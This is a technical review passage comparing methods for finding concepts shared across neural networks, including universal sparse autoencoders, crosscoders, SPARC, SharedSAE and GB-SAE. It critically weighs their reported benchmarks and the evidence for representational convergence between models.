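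Later methods have outperformed MACO in their developers' own tests. *VITAL* (2025) reports more understandable images in a study of 58 people. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared MACO with their own EnergyDPS on 100 features of DINOv3, DINOv2's successor. EnergyDPS steers a diffusion model, a type of image generator, towards images that activate the feature. Without being told which method had made the images, four people and two AI models rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of four images showed a common concept. The average human rating was 2.92 for EnergyDPS and 1.92 for MACO.

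All four people preferred EnergyDPS, but one rated it 2.55 points higher and the other three only 0.13 to 0.42 points higher, so the large average difference comes mostly from one person. The comparison may also be unfair to MACO. Zhou and colleagues expand the abbreviation as "masked augmentation-consistency optimization" and describe a method that changes pixels directly, whereas the original MACO changes only phases.

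EnergyDPS could be a worse tool for comparing models, even if it is clearer. A diffusion model has learned what photographs look like and fills in plausible detail, so it is hard to tell what came from the network under study. Fel and colleagues avoided learned image generators for this reason, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may favour natural-looking images. If DINOv2 and SigLIP respond to a concept in different but unnatural ways, the generator might hide the difference.

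*Capability ≠ Interpretability*, which found DINOv2 and SigLIP harder to interpret than ViT, gives a better idea of how far to trust the names. For each feature, participants saw a MACO image, nine photographs that strongly activated it and heatmaps of where it fired. Some then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected it to fire. Their median scores were 86 for ViT, 71.4 for SigLIP and 71 for DINOv2, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Others described the feature in words and rated their confidence. They were most confident about DINOv2, but their descriptions agreed least for that model.

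The features in that study came from ordinary SAEs, one for each model, and the researchers trained a second SAE on each model to check that the features were stable. About 84% of DINOv2's features, 77% of SigLIP's and 80% of ViT's had a counterpart in the second SAE with a cosine above 0.5. The matching rule was looser than in the USAE paper, since several features could share a counterpart. Still, these figures are far above the 23–38% overlap between the USAE and ordinary SAEs, so different starting weights probably do not explain most of that mismatch.

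People also understood features better in models whose features fire on small, well-defined regions. Unlike a box corner, converging lines and tilted scenes can extend across a whole photograph, so several of the concepts that Thasarathan and colleagues attribute to DINOv2 alone may be among the hardest for other people to recognise.

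## Whether a shared entry means a shared concept

If three models share entry 12, they could all use it, use it on the same patches, or use it to represent the same thing. Thasarathan and colleagues measured the first with firing entropy and the second with co-fires, but neither measure shows whether the entry represents the same thing in each model. For example, entry 12 could fire in two models on the same photographs of dogs on lawns, yet one model may be responding to the dog and the other to the grass. Telling these apart would require images with only one of the two, such as a dog on a carpet or an empty lawn.

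Three other teams have since trained their own USAEs as a comparison for new methods. Their results help to separate use, timing and meaning, although each team was also arguing for a competing method.

### Crosscoders

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, introduced a related design called the crosscoder in 2024. It also has one numbered list of concepts and a separate decoder for each source of activations, such as the layers of one model or a model before and after further training. The encoder, however, combines all the sources into a single code:

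Z = ReLU(W₁A₁ + W₂A₂ + W₃A₃ + b)

Each input has one code that all the models share, so entry 12 cannot fire for one model and not for another. To find out which model an entry belongs to, researchers compare the lengths of its directions in the models' decoders. If the length is close to zero in one decoder, the entry contributes almost nothing to that model's reconstruction.

A crosscoder needs activations from every source to compute its code as designed. In a USAE, each model produces its own code, so disagreements between models are visible. Someone who has only DINOv2 can also still use the dictionary.

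### Forcing models to use the same entries

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues designed SPARC (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) to prevent such disagreements. Like a USAE, SPARC has an encoder and a decoder for each network. But it adds up the networks' scores for each entry and selects the K entries with the largest totals, a rule called Global TopK. Every network must use those entries, though each keeps its own scores for them.

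For example, suppose K is 1 and three entries score 5, 4 and 0 for DINOv2 and 0, 4 and 5 for CLIP. Separately, DINOv2 would use entry 1 and CLIP would use entry 3. The combined scores are 5, 8 and 5, so both models have to use entry 2, even though it isn't the highest-scoring entry for either.

SPARC also has a cross-model loss, which penalises errors in rebuilding one network's activations from another network's code. The team trained SPARC, three variants of it and a USAE on DINOv2 and on CLIP's image and text networks, using captioned photographs. They called an entry dead in a network if it did not fire there, and alive otherwise. To compare an entry's meaning across networks, they took the 50 test images that activated it most in each network and counted their labels. To calculate the label overlap between two networks, they took the smaller and larger count for each label, then divided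 the sum of the smaller counts by the sum of the larger ones. If one network's images show 40 dogs and 10 cats and the other's show 30 dogs and 20 cats, the overlap is (30 + 10) / (40 + 20), or 0.67.

| Method | Entries alive in all three networks | Label overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Separate selection, no cross-model loss | 85.7% | 0.17 |
| Separate selection, cross-model loss | 43.6% | 0.26 |
| Global TopK, no cross-model loss | 98.2% | 0.73 |
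| Global TopK, cross-model loss (SPARC) | 84.4% | 0.80 |
| USAE | 45.3% | 0.22 |

SPARC does much better than the USAE on both measures. But the first row describes what are in effect three ordinary SAEs whose entries are numbered independently, and 85.7% of those entries are still alive in all three networks, slightly more than in SPARC. So an entry being alive in every network is no evidence that it means the same thing in each.

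In the same row, entries with no connection score 0.17 for label overlap, perhaps because labels such as "person" are so common. That score is a rough floor, and the USAE's 0.22 is barely higher. At face value, this suggests that training gave the USAE's entries almost no shared meaning.

Most of SPARC's advantage comes from Global TopK, which raises the overlap from 0.17 to 0.73 even without a cross-model loss term in training. Some of this gain comes from how overlap is measured. An entry can fire only on images for which Global TopK selects it, on average 0.8% of the test set (64 / 8,192), or fewer than 1,000 images. Every network's top 50 images for that entry come from this same small pool. If most of the pool shows dogs on lawns, the labels will overlap even if one network responds to the dogs and another to the grass.

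The difference was smaller in a more practical test. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues took the code for a word from CLIP's text network and used it to locate the named object in a photograph through DINOv2, which was trained without text. On a measure of how well the predicted region matches the true one, SPARC scored 0.143, the variant with separate selection 0.129 and the USAE 0.100. The variant's much lower label overlap therefore reduced its score only slightly. CLIP, which was trained to match images with text, scored 0.157 without any dictionary.

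This USAE also seems to have trained badly. Its R² for rebuilding DINOv2's activations was 0.11, compared with 0.77 in the original paper. Its entries were less coherent than SPARC's even within one network. For DINOv2, the most common label appeared on 54% of an entry's top 50 images, compared with 69% in SPARC. In a larger run with ten networks, the USAE's score for rebuilding one text network's activations was 0.79 whichever network supplied the code, although a caption's own code should do better than a code from the picture.

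The set-up probably explains some of this. Besides using whole-image activations, the team matched the USAE's main settings to SPARC's and did not report standardizing the activations, although Thasarathan and colleagues had standardized theirs. But in a run with DINOv2, ViT and a third vision model, Swin, SPARC reconstructed Swin's activations with an R² of −1.57, far worse than guessing the average, while the USAE's R² was 0.15.

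### Letting each model choose alone

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would still select the same entries if each selected them independently. They used four language models with one to two billion parameters: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. These models split text differently, so "1989" may be one piece in one model and two in another. The team therefore compared activations only at points where the same stretch of text ended in all four models.

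SharedSAE adds up the models' scores, as SPARC does, but first scales them so that a model with large activations cannot dominate. In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model selects the entries for all four, which prepares each model to select entries alone later. The team compared the dictionaries on three measures: the share of variance they explained, how many of the 128 entries each model selected for a piece of text were common to all four, and how well an entry's strengths correlated across models.

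| Dictionary | Variance explained | Entries common to all four models, of 128 | Median correlation of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | 0.831 | – | 0.43, after matching |
| SharedSAE | 0.803 | 58.9 | 0.79 |
| USAE | 0.760 | 49.5 | 0 |
| SPARC | 0.613 | 49.2 | 0 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | – | – |

SPARC's average is low mainly because it explained only 25% of the variance for Gemma. For the other three models it explained 73–75%, close to the USAE's 74–76%. The USAE also needed longer training. Its average rose from 0.604 after 8 passes through the data to 0.760 after 64, while SPARC's score with shared selection rose only from 0.702 to 0.732. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues gave both methods the same number of passes, which may have put the USAE at a disadvantage.

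The USAE's models agreed on 49.5 of 128 entries, when chance would give about three, yet their median correlation was zero. This is possible because the median counts every entry once, however rarely it fires, whereas a few frequent entries account for much of the agreement on any one piece of text. Among entries that fired often enough to compare, two models typically shared 28 of their 50 strongest positions for a USAE entry, compared with 31.5 for SharedSAE and 13.5 for separate SAEs matched afterwards. The USAE had thus learned some frequent entries that the models used alike and many rarer ones that they did not. This resembles the original vision result, in which only the first 100 or 200 concepts reliably co-fired.

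These figures come from the team's own version of the USAE, which differs from the original in some training settings. Ognev and colleagues also contradict themselves about the method. Their introduction lists the USAE among methods that need every model to select entries, but their related-work section correctly calls it the only earlier method that can run on a single model.

Their results also bear on whether a sparse code translates between models better than a direct linear map. A linear map fitted to each pair of models explained 61% of the variance on average, about the same as the USAE's cross-model score of 64%. SharedSAE did better, but the target model's scores had influenced which entries its code used. In a stricter test, the team chose the entries using only one model's scores, decoded the code into another model's activations, substituted these for the originals and measured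 how well that model still predicted the next piece of text. On a scale where 1 means no change and 0 is no better than using an average activation, the score was 0.94, compared with 0.95–0.97 for the model's own code. This is good evidence that SharedSAE's codes carry over between language models, but the team did not report the same test for the USAE.

To test whether an entry means the same thing in different models, the team had a language model describe 100 of SharedSAE's entries, then scored each description on all four models. Only 17% of the descriptions were clear enough in at least one model to pass the team's threshold of 0.9. These averaged 0.85 over all four models, so a good description usually carried over to the other models. The models differed more in how they used an entry. Scores for how much an entry influences a model's output had an average correlation of only 0.48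 between models. The USAE did not undergo either test.

Ognev and colleagues also checked whether entries that seemed to belong to one model really did. They found 1,397 such entries using 20,000 pieces of text, but only 305 still qualified when they used 100,000. They then took 66 entries that looked especially exclusive and examined the encoders' scores from before TopK discarded the smaller ones. Other models responded to 41 of the entries, and only 24 were exclusive to one model. The perspective concepts that Thasarathan and colleagues attributed to DINOv2 alone need the same check.

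### One set of directions for every model

Another objection is that a USAE aligns only the entry numbers. Its "dog face" entry has one direction in DINOv2 and another in SigLIP, so each model still has its own version of the concept. Zhu and Luo (2026) argue in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* that such concepts cannot be reused across models. Their alternative, GB-SAE, has one dictionary of directions shared by all the models and a private dictionary for each.

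GB-SAE first multiplies each model's activations by a fixed random table to bring them to a common length. All the models then use the same encoder. For each entry, training learns a gate g between 0 and 1, which divides the entry between the two dictionaries:

Â = (gZ)D_shared + ((1 − g)Z)D_private

An entry contributes almost entirely through the shared dictionary when its gate is near 1, and almost entirely through the private dictionary when its gate is near 0. Another loss encourages the models to use the same shared entries with similar strengths.

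Zhu and Luo tested GB-SAE on ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2, the three models from the USAE paper, and trained a USAE and SPARC for comparison. The USAE's average R² was 0.61 when it reconstructed a model's activations from that model's own code and 0.20 when it used another model's code. SPARC's averages were 0.55 and 0.41. The USAE therefore worked normally within each model, unlike in the run with CLIP, but reconstructed activations poorly from another model's code. SPARC's higher cross-model score may be partly due to Global TopK, which uses the target model's scores to choose the entries. That would give the code information about the activation it is supposed to predict.

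Zhu and Luo compare the GB-SAE shared dictionary's score of 0.54 with those cross-model scores. But their test rebuilds each model's activations from that model's own code, so nothing is translated from one model to another. The USAE's within-model score of 0.61 is the fairer comparison.

The objection is also weak. Because positions in different models' activations do not correspond, a concept will normally have different directions in DINOv2 and SigLIP. If "dog face" is (1, 0) in one and (0, 1) in the other, a single direction halfway between them is 45 degrees off in both. A common direction would work only if each model first had its own learned map into a common space. GB-SAE's random tables do not provide one, because they are fixed and do not depend on what the activations mean. When Zhu and Luo later added CLIP, they replaced the random table with a learned one, which is a model-specific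 part much like those they object to.

GB-SAE's R² score also suggests that its three models use the shared dictionary differently. If all three produced the same shared code for a patch, the dictionary would have to match three unrelated activations with one output. For activations of similar variance, the average R² could then be at most about a third. The actual score of 0.54 implies that the codes differ considerably, and some shared entries may serve mainly one model.

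A search test supports the same conclusion. Using four models and 5,000 images, the researchers took the shared reconstruction of an image from one model and looked for the most similar reconstruction from another. The closest match came from the same image only 3% of the time. That is far above chance, but if the codes had been identical, the match would have been correct almost every time.

### How much the models themselves share

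All these methods raise the question of how similar the models were before anyone trained a dictionary on them. In 2024, Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become larger and more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text. The name refers to Plato's idea of a single reality behind appearances. If the hypothesis is right, it would help explain why one dictionary can serve several models.

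Researchers disagree about how far this convergence goes. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) challenges it, re-examining similarity between different kinds of data on a larger scale. Mahner and colleagues describe other objections. Some similarity measures rise just because networks are wider or deeper, and the agreement that remains after correcting for this is mainly about which inputs are close neighbours. Networks can also behave alike while representing their inputs very differently.

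The study of 162 vision models by Mahner and colleagues is a better guide to what such models share than any of the dictionaries, because it analysed each model separately and nothing in the analyses rewarded agreement. The models included 99 convolutional networks and 51 transformers. Universality scores for their dimensions ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, while repeated analyses of the same model typically agreed at 0.84, so even the most universal dimensions recurred only in part. Eighty percent of the models had at least one dimension in the most universal quarter and at least one in the least universal quarter.

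Universal dimensions mostly grouped images by what they showed, such as animals or food. Neither architecture, training objective, data, size nor performance alone explained which dimensions became universal. Models with more universal dimensions better predicted both people's judgements of which objects are similar and activity in a part of the macaque brain that responds to objects. These results support a limited form of convergence, in which models share some broad categories but differ in much else.

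A dictionary trained to find shared concepts cannot by itself measure how far networks share them, because its results depend heavily on how it was trained. In experiments by Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues, label overlap for the same three networks and the same images ranged from 0.17 to 0.80 when only the selection rule and the loss changed. Training may force agreement between networks or miss agreement that exists, so the score may be too high or too low.

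Measures of how evenly models use an entry are especially easy to misread. Ognev and colleagues calculated how many of their four models effectively used each entry, a measure much like firing entropy, and obtained 3.88 for SharedSAE. When they shuffled the entries among others that fired about equally often, so that entry numbers no longer matched across models, the result was still 3.65. The peak of more than 1,000 USAE concepts with firing entropy near 1 needs a similar control, such as a second USAE trained with each DINOv2 activation paired with SigLIP and ViT activations from unrelated patches. If the second USAE also produced about 1,000 such concepts, the original peak would not be evidence that the models had anything in common.
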